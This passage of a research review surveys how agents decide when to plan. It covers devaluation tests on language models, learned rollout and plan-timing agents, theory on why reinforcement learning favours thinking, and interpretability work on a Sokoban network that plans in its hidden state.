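As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a devaluation test with these controls on a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber cite GPT-3's performance on the two-step task as a sign that such an agent can be goal-directed, but that result has other possible explanations, described in the previous section.

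Schmied and colleagues nearly tested for habits of repetition when they gave Gemma 2 models a record of earlier choices among ten buttons, in which one choice appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-weight model did so only 14% of the time. The small model's behaviour resembles a habit that stores no values, but its weights had not changed through practice, because the repetitions were in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training to imitate text.

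Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested how four newer models responded when the odds changed. The models played rock-paper-scissors and chose between two opponents, one of whom they could beat 70% of the time. After 40 rounds, the opponents' odds swapped. ChatGPT was insensitive to the change when it had been given a rule. This differs from a devaluation test because the models kept seeing wins and losses, and the chance of winning changed rather than the value of a win. The behaviour also came from an instruction rather than long practice.

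More basically, the outcome must matter to the agent before it is devalued. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different kinds of animals. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. In blind comparisons, work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they were able to improve.

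Writing quality is a less direct measure than a choice between two responses, and a model trained to earn an outcome might depend more on that outcome. Still, if these models had lost their preferred outcome, they would probably have performed the same. They would then have looked habitual on a devaluation test, even though that outcome had never controlled their work.

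## Agents that can choose to stop and plan

In a devaluation test, researchers have to infer from an agent's choices whether it planned. They can instead make planning one of the agent's actions, so that a log of those actions records when it planned. The agent can then either move or spend time imagining where its moves would lead. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017) introduced an early agent of this kind. It could take any number of imagined steps before each real one, and it learned to balance reward against the computation used for imagining.

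An agent can learn when to plan only if it can choose not to plan. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gave an agent a learned model of its environment and typically had it take 19 imagined steps before every real one. After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5% of its Sokoban puzzles, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the imagined steps. Because the agent had to plan before every move, it could learn how to plan but not when to do so.

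### A network that learns when to imagine a route

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) trains a network that can choose to stop and plan, and compares it with people. The task is a four-by-four grid maze with visible walls and a hidden goal, where a player who leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. When the player finds the goal, the program moves them to a random square, and they then have to return to the same goal as many times as possible before 20 seconds run out.

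The network has 100 recurrent units. At each iteration it selects one of four moves or a rollout, which works as follows:

1. The network draws an imagined move from its current policy, the probabilities it gives to each action.
2. A learned world model predicts where that move would lead, and the network draws another imagined move from there.
3. The rollout ends after eight imagined moves, or sooner if it reaches the square where the network expects the goal to be.
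4. The network receives the imagined moves as an extra input, with a signal for whether they reached the goal.

A move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120. An agent that never plans can make 50 moves in an episode, and every ten rollouts take as long as three moves. Jensen and colleagues gave the agent no built-in guidance on when to use rollouts, and training did not directly reward informative ones. They trained the agent on 8 million episodes and then froze its weights. Those episodes covered about 3% of the possible mazes, so most of the test mazes were new to it.

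The trained agents chose a rollout on about 30% of iterations. They chose rollouts more often when they were far from the goal and early in a trial, just after the program had moved them. The 94 people who played the game also thought longest in these situations. The researchers estimated thinking time by adjusting each response time for how long that person needed to respond when the game displayed the best route.

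The researchers then made the agents follow each person's moves and recorded, at every new square, the probability that the agent would choose a rollout. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.272. After controlling for distance, the agents' correlation fell to 0.070, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in thinking time. Single response times are noisy, so even a good model would not predict them closely. Still, most of the similarity shown here between the agents and the people is a tendency to think longer about longer routes.

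### What the rollouts contribute

Three tests on the trained agents show that the rollouts were useful. The agents earned fewer rewards per episode when Jensen and colleagues prevented rollouts, and also when the agents performed the usual number of rollouts at random times, so timing mattered too. In the third test, the researchers forced up to 15 rollouts just after an agent had found the goal, then allowed no more. The more rollouts the agent had performed, the fewer moves it needed to return to the goal. The improvement was much smaller if the network did not receive the results of those rollouts, so most of the benefit came from the information in them.

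The researchers also kept the maze, the square and the network's activity the same, and drew rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The successful rollout made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. This meets the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set, since the network forms sequences of actions, predicts where they lead and acts differently as a result. The network learned when to start a rollout and how to use the result, but the researchers supplied the rollout procedure and trained the world model explicitly, so this is weaker evidence that planning can arise unaided.

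### Planning as refinement of one policy

Jensen and colleagues propose that an agent has only one policy, which planning improves, whereas most theories of arbitration have a habitual system and a planning system that each recommend an action. Each rollout changes the network's activity, which changes the probability of each move, and the next rollout draws on the new probabilities. An agent that pauses to plan therefore uses the same policy it would have used immediately, but after several corrections.

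Each correction resembles a step of reinforcement learning:

Δh ∝ (R − b) × ∇_h log P(τ)

Here h is the network's activity, τ is the imagined sequence, P(τ) is its probability under the current policy, R is how good the sequence was, and b is a baseline. The last term is the direction of change in h that would make the sequence more likely. The activity moves in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below b. Training applies a similar rule to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Jensen and colleagues compared the network's actual changes in activity with this rule and expect refinement to be the main mechanism. They did not directly test whether the network can also store several imagined routes and pick the best.

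Recordings from three rats offer some support for the refinement account. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus that normally fire at particular places can fire in sequence, as if the rat were running a route. If such a replay reached the known goal without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the first replayed step 62% of the time, against 40% for comparison replays. Later replays in a series also reached the goal more often. Both patterns fit the account, but the recordings cannot show that a replay caused the better move. The rats also had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward, so they lost little by planning.

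If the refinement account is right, there is no separate habit pathway, so an experimenter could not silence one, as Schulz and Scheuber's design requires. The experimenter could only stop the refinement and observe what the unrefined policy does. Practice improves that policy. Networks of every size that Jensen and colleagues trained performed more rollouts early in training than later, and smaller networks often performed more than larger ones. Theories based on uncertainty also predict that planning fades with experience, but in these networks it fades without competition between two systems.

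The agent has learned from reward in which situations a rollout tends to be worth the 120 milliseconds it takes. Unlike an agent following the rule of Keramati and colleagues, it does not estimate the value of information before it plans. Its decision to plan is therefore close to a habit, as Kool and colleagues suggested it might be in people.

### Language models that decide when to write a plan

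A language-model agent can plan openly by writing a plan before it acts. A common method, ReAct, prompts the model to reason before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that an agent should write a new plan only when

E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

V is the future reward the agent can expect in context c if it follows a given plan. The costs are the text it has to generate, the time this takes, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. They model the instability as

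C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the same rate of replanning does five times as much harm. The theories of human arbitration described earlier have no equivalent of this term, although they do predict less planning when an agent's model is unreliable.

The agent is a single language model that either begins its reply with a plan or gives only an action. It never calculates these quantities, but training is supposed to make it behave as if it followed the rule.

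Paglieri and colleagues first tested fixed planning schedules on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, without further training. The model played Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, and searched for a target in a partly hidden graph. In both tasks it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the graph, an agent that planned at every step went back to where it had just been more often than any other agent. Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because it often ended up always planning or never planning.

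The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games of Crafter in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress in the game. Another copy of the smaller model learned from the same actions with the plans removed.

| Model and training | When it planned | Reward | Tokens generated |
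|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, no further training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion weights, no further training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion weights, no further training | Always | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion weights, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8 billion weights, reinforcement only | By choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion weights, imitation then reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
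| 8 billion weights, imitation then reinforcement | By choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as never planning and earned almost the same reward. The smaller model that had trained in both stages and chose when to plan did as well as the larger model on its best schedule, with 85% fewer tokens. This comparison shows that learning to plan helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing when to plan, because it doesn't include a smaller model that had the same training but planned on a fixed schedule. By an AI judge's ratings, reinforcement raised the share of plans the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share it replaced for a good reason from 35% to 41%, but many plans still fell into neither group.

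Freedom to replan can also harm an agent that has not learned to use it. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), language models doing difficult tasks on websites performed more consistently when their plan was fixed at the start than when a single agent could revise its plan along the way. The agents that could revise often repeated the same actions or lost track of their progress.

When Paglieri and colleagues penalized their agent for each token of a plan, it planned less often and more briefly, as expected. Its score hardly changed, although we would expect a drop if the plans had still been useful. The researchers suggest that the agent had begun to do the same planning inside its weights. It could equally have learned habits that were good enough for the game, and its score is consistent with both explanations.

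### Choosing between a reflex and a planner

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) put the two kinds of control in entirely separate components. A reactive policy maps observations straight to actions, and a conventional search program plans with a perfect model of the task. A third component, the meta-policy, learns by model-free reinforcement which of the two to use and whether to request a short, medium or long plan.

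Every action takes one unit of time, and planning takes another half unit for each step of the plan. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore takes 10 + 5 = 15 units. If the reactive policy would reach the same place in 10 steps, planning wastes 5 units, but if it would need 30 steps, planning halves the time.

The reactive policy consists of four networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, the agent measures its uncertainty as

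u = −Σ P(a) × ln P(a)

where P(a) is the average probability that the four networks give to action a. If all four are sure of the same action, u is near 0. If two are sure of left and two of right, u is 0.69. The meta-policy receives this score along with the distance to the goal and its own last choice, and it also sees the recent history of all three.

| Task | Time with learned choice | Time if always reactive | Time with best fixed plan length | Reactive share of learned choices |
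|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing three boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steering around obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned choice beat every fixed strategy, though only narrowly in two of the tasks. Labiosa and Hanna did not compare it with a simple rule such as planning whenever u passes a threshold, so the table does not show that the choice needs to be learned.

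The agent largely behaved as theories of uncertainty and effort predict. Its average time rose from 24.1 to 36.8 without the uncertainty score and to 43.5 without the history, which suggests that recent progress is at least as good a guide as momentary confidence. Using recent progress as a guide is broadly Lee and colleagues' idea of judging each system by its recent errors. The agent planned less when planning took more effort. When the researchers made the results of actions slightly random, reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70% and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. Long plans fell partly because the agent carries out each plan to the end without checking whether it is still on course.

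In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's actions, and the meta-policy called the planner less and less until it stopped calling it at all. This resembles overtraining in rats, in which planned actions gradually become habits. Relying on the uncertainty score could also make such an agent fail a devaluation test. If the goal became worthless but looked the same, the four networks would still agree on how to reach it, so the score would not prompt the agent to plan.

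### When the world does not wait

In Labiosa and Hanna's tasks, the environment doesn't change while the agent plans. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied games that keep running during planning. Their agent uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, and a small network called a gate decides whether to run the search for one, two, three or four frames of the game. While it runs, a fast reflex policy makes the moves. The average amount of search per frame is the same for every option, so any advantage has to come from timing.

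The gate outscored the best fixed setting in Pac-Man (2,370 against 2,149), Snake (16.5 against 14.9) and especially Tetris (45.6 against 27.6). In Tetris it searched briefly when the board was nearly empty and longer when the board was crowded and a badly placed piece would do more damage. In Pac-Man it searched for the shortest time when a ghost was close. Mistakes and delays are both most dangerous then, and delay was evidently the greater danger. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the gate searched for less time when less time was left on the clock.

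These results fit the prediction that an agent should plan more when a choice matters and less when time is short. They concern how long to plan rather than whether to plan, because even the shortest option in Pac-Man, Snake and Tetris includes 32 simulations.

### Why training would produce thinking at all

A thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent, so it is not obvious why training for reward would favour thinking. Hanna and Corrado (2025) analysed this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using a model in which an agent has an internal thought state as well as a situation in the world. An ordinary action changes the situation and may earn reward. A thought action changes only the thought state, but it can affect what the agent does next because the agent's policy depends on that state.

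An optimal agent provably never thinks. Suppose it would think k times and then act. Each thought delays later reward by one step, which discounts it by γ, so k thoughts multiply the value of that reward by γ^k. The agent would do better to take the same action immediately.

An agent that is still learning can nevertheless gain from thinking. An update to its policy selects a thought only if

γ × v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a), for every ordinary action a

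The left side is the discounted value of being in the same situation s with the new thought state τ′, and q is the value of acting now, in thought state τ. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent can expect 0.9 after a thought and 0.7 from its best immediate action. Thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so training favours it. If further training raises the value of acting immediately to 0.85, it then favours acting without the thought.

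For this to happen, the agent must already be capable of better behavior that a thought can trigger. That could explain why planning hurt Paglieri and colleagues' smaller model when it was trained with reinforcement alone, but helped when it was trained with imitation and then reinforcement. The theory also implies that an agent should think less as its immediate responses improve, just as Jensen and colleagues' networks came to use fewer rollouts. In practice, the agent may never stop thinking entirely, because a network with limited capacity or training cannot learn the best immediate response to every situation.

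Hanna and Corrado tested the precondition on 11 language models by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer at once, none got more than 7.2% right. With the intermediate sums written out, they got between 28.5% and 96.1% right. But the researchers supplied those sums, so the models only had to do the last addition. The test therefore shows that a good thought state helps these models, but not that they could have reached it on their own.

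In their other, more informative experiment, they trained a network to walk to one corner of a grid after the letter A and to the opposite corner after B, and let it output the letters itself. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The network learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a copy that could not output letters. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and about 15% later, which is roughly two letters in a 14-step episode.

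When the network output a letter, it was cueing a practised response, not predicting anything. Thinking in Hanna and Corrado's sense is therefore broader than planning, and an agent that learns to pause and think may only have learned to trigger its own habits.

### Planning that the record misses

An agent that can plan as a separate action may also plan within a single step, so a log of its planning actions can miss some planning, and a move made without a rollout is not necessarily habitual. Hanna and Corrado distinguish thinking that a policy selects as an action from computation inside the policy, and their theory covers only the first. In Jensen and colleagues' maze, forced rollouts helped slightly even when the network did not receive the results, so the extra processing had some value of its own.

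An agent may also write a plan and then ignore it, so a plan in the log doesn't prove that the agent followed it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which one component writes a plan and another carries out the task, with nothing to make the second follow the plan. One way to check is to replace the plan and see whether the agent's behavior changes. When people wrote the plans for Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent, it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it had never done on its own. Its actions can evidently depend on a written plan, but this result doesn't show how closely it follows the plans it writes itself.

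Researchers can't make such an edit when the plan exists only in a network's activity. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a few extra processing steps before the first move improved a network's play. Because this network had no planning action, researchers had to look for its plans inside it.

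## A Sokoban network that plans in its hidden state

The player in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so a push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable. For example, a box pushed onto its target may block the only way into a corridor where another box still has to be moved. A player who pushes boxes onto targets at every opportunity will quickly get stuck on such a level.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, wanted to know whether a network could learn to cope with such traps without a built-in planner. Their network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers form its hidden state, which carries over from one move to the next. A layer updates each square using the picture of the board, the activity of other layers and its own activity on the surrounding squares. The whole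 stack runs three times before every move, and each run is a "tick":

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here, s is the hidden state, i_t is the processed picture of the board at move t, and f is one pass through the three layers. The network therefore has nine layers of calculation for each move and can carry an unfinished calculation over to the next. No part of the network is designed to simulate the game, and its training was model-free.

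After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. A large network without a hidden state solved 96%, and three designs with built-in planning-like structure solved between 56% and 84%. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar layouts, learn from limited data and make good use of extra thinking time. A large enough collection of rules of thumb might do the first two, so later researchers focused on the third.

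### What extra thinking time changes

Guez and colleagues gave the network more time by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose hidden state was not laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra steps.

The medium set contains only levels that a smaller network failed ten times with its memory wiped after every move, so it favours levels where continuing a calculation from one move to the next helps. On ordinary levels, the full network had almost no room to improve.

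*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examined a new copy of the network trained for 2 billion steps. Six waiting steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On one larger board, the network succeeded with up to 16 waiting steps but failed with 32 or more.

Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without that time. The network was therefore greedy by default on these levels, and waiting let it avoid a push that it could not undo.

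If the network worked like a standard search program, it should also need more time on levels that require more searching. The researchers compared it with A\*, an algorithm that repeatedly extends whichever partial solution looks most promising. The number of positions A\* had to expand was at best weakly related to the number of waiting steps the network needed. This is evidence against the network searching the way A\* does, but not against planning in general, since different levels could be hard for another planning method.

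The benefit, which the researchers measured as the solve rate with eight waiting steps minus the rate with none, also changed during training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suspect that the network had become better at judging when to think on medium levels. It may also have learned better immediate responses, leaving less for extra thinking to improve.

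### Pacing before a push

The trained network sometimes gains extra time by walking the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. This copy's version of the game deducted 0.1 points per step, so a four-step loop loses 0.4 points, while completing the level earns 10. Such a loop is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of completing the level by more than about 4 percentage points. Training also discounted later rewards by 3% a step, so the improvement must be even larger.

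Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The median starting step was 4 and the mean was 8.3, so pacing is concentrated at the start, when the most boxes are still out of place.

Early timing alone wouldn't show that pacing serves any purpose, since a confused player might also wander at the start. Three experiments in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* make that explanation less likely:

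- Six waiting steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops.
- When the network was about to begin a loop, the researchers made it wait for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps, which is as long as a typical solution.
- The researchers trained new copies that could choose to wait, at a cost of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The cheaper waiting was, the more these copies waited, while the total time they spent looping or waiting stayed about the same.

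Some loops remained in every experiment. The researchers accept that a minority may be accidental, but most seem to give the network more time to plan.

These results suggest a different kind of switch from the one in theories of arbitration. The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so it has no habitual mode that uses less computation, but its plan may be more or less complete when it acts. A greedy first push that looks like a habit can come from an incomplete plan. In this respect the network resembles the one that Jensen and colleagues trained, in which thinking refines a single policy.

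The cause of the pacing is less clear. A probe trained to detect pacing from the network's activity scored 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes". The researchers concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in a loop. The player may wander until the plan for some push becomes strong enough, in which case the network would need no separate signal to pause for planning.

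### Reading the plan from the network's activity

To look for the plan itself, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. They trained another to predict whether the player would push a box off the square and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never". Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

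"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each answer separately:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "up", precision is the share of squares the probe labels "up" that are truly "up", and recall is the share of truly "up" squares that the probe labels "up". The box probe on the second layer had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920 for "up", which gives an F1 of 0.91.

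Averaged over all five answers, the second-layer probes scored about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the player. The same kind of probe scored only 0.25 and 0.23 when given the picture of the square instead of the network's activity, and only 0.52 and 0.46 when also given the eight neighbouring squares. The network had evidently computed much of the information that the probes decoded.

Accurate forecasts could still come from a memorised routine, so Bush and colleagues watched how the forecasts developed. The decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route for a box went down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the player from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the first one. In another level, the routes for two boxes led to the same target, but one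 of the boxes could reach no other target. The other box's route then changed to lead elsewhere.

The network could also plan on boards unlike any in its training. When the researchers removed the player, routes still formed between boxes and targets. When they added a wall across a route, the network found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it updated its plan in some levels but not others. These are individual examples on boards the researchers designed, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

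Two larger tests support the same interpretation. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans predicted the later moves of the player and boxes steadily better. The researchers also built levels in which an easy push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. The network needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. During the wait, the decoded route extended backward from the far end of the corridor, and the first push changed once the route reached the entrance.

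A similar probe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* helps explain pacing. On hard levels, the decoded plan scored 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at the same step in levels without a loop. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points a step, compared with 0.60 without a loop. A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster improvement is weak evidence by itself. The low starting score is more informative because it indicates that the player tends to pace when its plan is unusually poor.

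### Making the network follow a worse plan

To find out whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it directly. Each answer of a probe corresponds to a pattern of 32 numbers, and adding that pattern to the network's activity at a square pushes the plan there toward that answer:

new activity = old activity + pattern for the chosen answer

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

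| Layer changed | Player takes long path | Control | Box takes long path | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained patterns worked much more often than the controls. The control results varied widely between random patterns, so the exact margins are uncertain, especially for boxes in the first layer. The changes worked less well without the "never" marks, particularly for the player's path. Much of the effect on the player may therefore have come from blocking the short path, after which the network found the long one without further help.

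Another experiment avoids this problem by improving the network's play. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that an early push would block. The network solved none of them without waiting, but it solved the vast majority when it had enough extra steps. Instead of giving it extra steps, the researchers then wrote part of the correct plan into its hidden state, such as the player's step into the corridor. When they did this in the most suitable layers, the network solved levels that it would otherwise have failed. The extra steps had therefore probably helped by giving the network time to produce that part of the plan.

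Control was weaker on ordinary difficult levels than on the handcrafted ones, which were fairly simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports an attempt to redirect individual moves in the hard set. Changing a box's planned direction produced the intended push 49% of the time, and changing the player's planned direction worked 7% of the time. Many of the requested pushes would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, the success rates rose to 83% for boxes and 21% for the player.

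The network often resisted a bad instruction and returned to a better route once the intervention stopped. This makes the plan harder to control, but it is also expected if the network keeps evaluating its plans. The player's path had less influence than the boxes' routes, probably because the network works it out mainly from where the boxes have to go.

### When planning appears during training

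Bush and colleagues examined checkpoints of their network from the first 50 million steps, a fifth of its training. They trained new probes at each checkpoint, because the future moves the probes had to predict changed as the network's behavior changed. They then measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved when it waited five steps before acting.

The network's benefit from extra time and the probes' ability to read its plans rose together. The benefit became reliable only when the probes could read the plans fairly well. Checkpoints that benefited more also showed more improvement in the decoded plan over the 15 extra ticks. Plans kept getting slightly easier to read after 50 million steps, but most of the change came early.

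This is the most direct evidence of the onset of planning in this network, because it links an internal change to a change in behaviour, but it is still a correlation within one training run. Many abilities improve together early in training, so one might not cause another. An inexperienced network also behaves more erratically, which makes its future moves harder to predict whether or not it has a plan. The interventions show that plans affect behaviour in the finished network, but Bush and colleagues did not report repeating them at each checkpoint.

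### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism from the weights of the 2-billion-step network. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board with one number per square. The paper identifies 59 channels that hold parts of the plan and calls them path channels. High activity at a square in a "box down" channel, for example, means that the player will push a box down when it reaches that square.

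To test whether the network uses the path channels to make decisions or only to record decisions made elsewhere, the researchers erased what these channels carried over from earlier moves but let them respond to the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

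The channels also gave better control than the probes. Editing the box channels redirected the next move in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for the earlier box probe. For the player's movements, the rate was 53% with the channels and 21% with the probe. A probe learns from any activity that predicts future moves, even if that activity doesn't affect them, so it can include channels that are useless for steering.

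Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has gone through, then moves into a short-term one.

The weights that connect the channels come in small grids called kernels, which pass activity from a square to its neighbours. They do most of the work of building a route. Suppose that a target lies two rows below a box and two columns to its right, with open floor between them. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network on a board with two equally good routes like these:

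1. **Starting the routes.** The picture of the board activates the "box down" and "box right" channels around the box and the target. At the box's own square, both directions begin with similar strength.
2. **Extending them.** Forward kernels lengthen each route from the box, and backward kernels lengthen it from the target. Other kernels let a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when they have to.
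3. **Stopping them.** Walls and targets add negative activity, which keeps a route from running into an obstacle or past its destination.
4. **Choosing a direction.** At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. "Down" is slightly stronger and wins by the last tick of the network's second step.
5. **Making a move.** Channels for the player's movements copy the box's route, shifted to the squares from which the player has to push. A further set of channels picks out the player's next move.

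A small lead can settle the choice in step 4 because it grows with each update. By the end of training, a short-term channel strengthens its own direction with an average weight of about 0.5 and suppresses the others with a weight of about 0.2. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and we ignore all other inputs, one update gives

down = 0.5 × 0.52 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.160

right = 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.146

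"Down" now leads "right" by nearly 10%, up from 4%. After five such updates, "right" would be below zero. In the real network, other inputs keep the winning signal from fading. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active and the network did not settle on either.

They also looked for this mechanism in earlier checkpoints, using the score

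(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The score went from −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. This looks like a sudden onset, but the score reaches +1 as soon as "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. The weights themselves kept growing long afterwards. The score therefore dates the first appearance of the pattern, not the point at which it became strong enough to guide play.

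### Pruning a dead end

The kernels that extend a route can also remove it. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20-by-20 board, where the network was building a route backwards from the target. At a fork, the route could go straight on or turn. The straight option won, as it usually does, but it led to a wall. Negative activity from the wall then spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the fork. The other branch became active and met the route coming from the box.

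When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive instead, the network tried to take the route through the wall. They made a similar change in 512 levels, at squares where negative activity had appeared just before part of a neighbouring route collapsed. This kept the route from collapsing in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. The lower rate for short-term channels makes sense because directions also suppress each other there, which the change does not prevent.

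Pruning is good evidence that the network evaluates its plans, since an obstacle far along a route can change the first push. The earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had reported with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing several plans, partly because the researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. The later work, however, shows a form of comparison in which two routes are active at once and the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This comparison relies on the strength of activity, not on a separate estimate of each plan's reward.

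The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths, so it can choose the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly completed routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the strength of these channels as a rough learned value function, and they call the network a mesa-optimizer.

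The mechanism also helps explain the earlier results on thinking time. Each kernel extends a route by only one square, so a long corridor takes more ticks than a short one. The network extends many routes in parallel, so extra alternatives may add little time, whereas A\* has to expand them one by one. That could be why the time the network needs follows the length of the solution more closely than the amount of work A\* does.

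On boards much larger than those in training, the network's activity fades as a route gets longer. The original network could solve a series of zig-zag boards only up to 15 by 15 squares, however long it waited. The analysis suggested strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes, and multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve these boards up to 25 by 25. It still failed on much larger boards, and a larger multiplier could make its activity chaotic.

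### What the mechanism leaves unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The player sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, then returning to the first, and the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch boxes. Moving the player by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. In one simple level described in the earlier paper, the player keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, although the network avoids that conflict elsewhere.

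The main features do not seem to be specific to one training run. Four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. All five have a hidden state laid out like the board, which makes it easy to build a route square by square.

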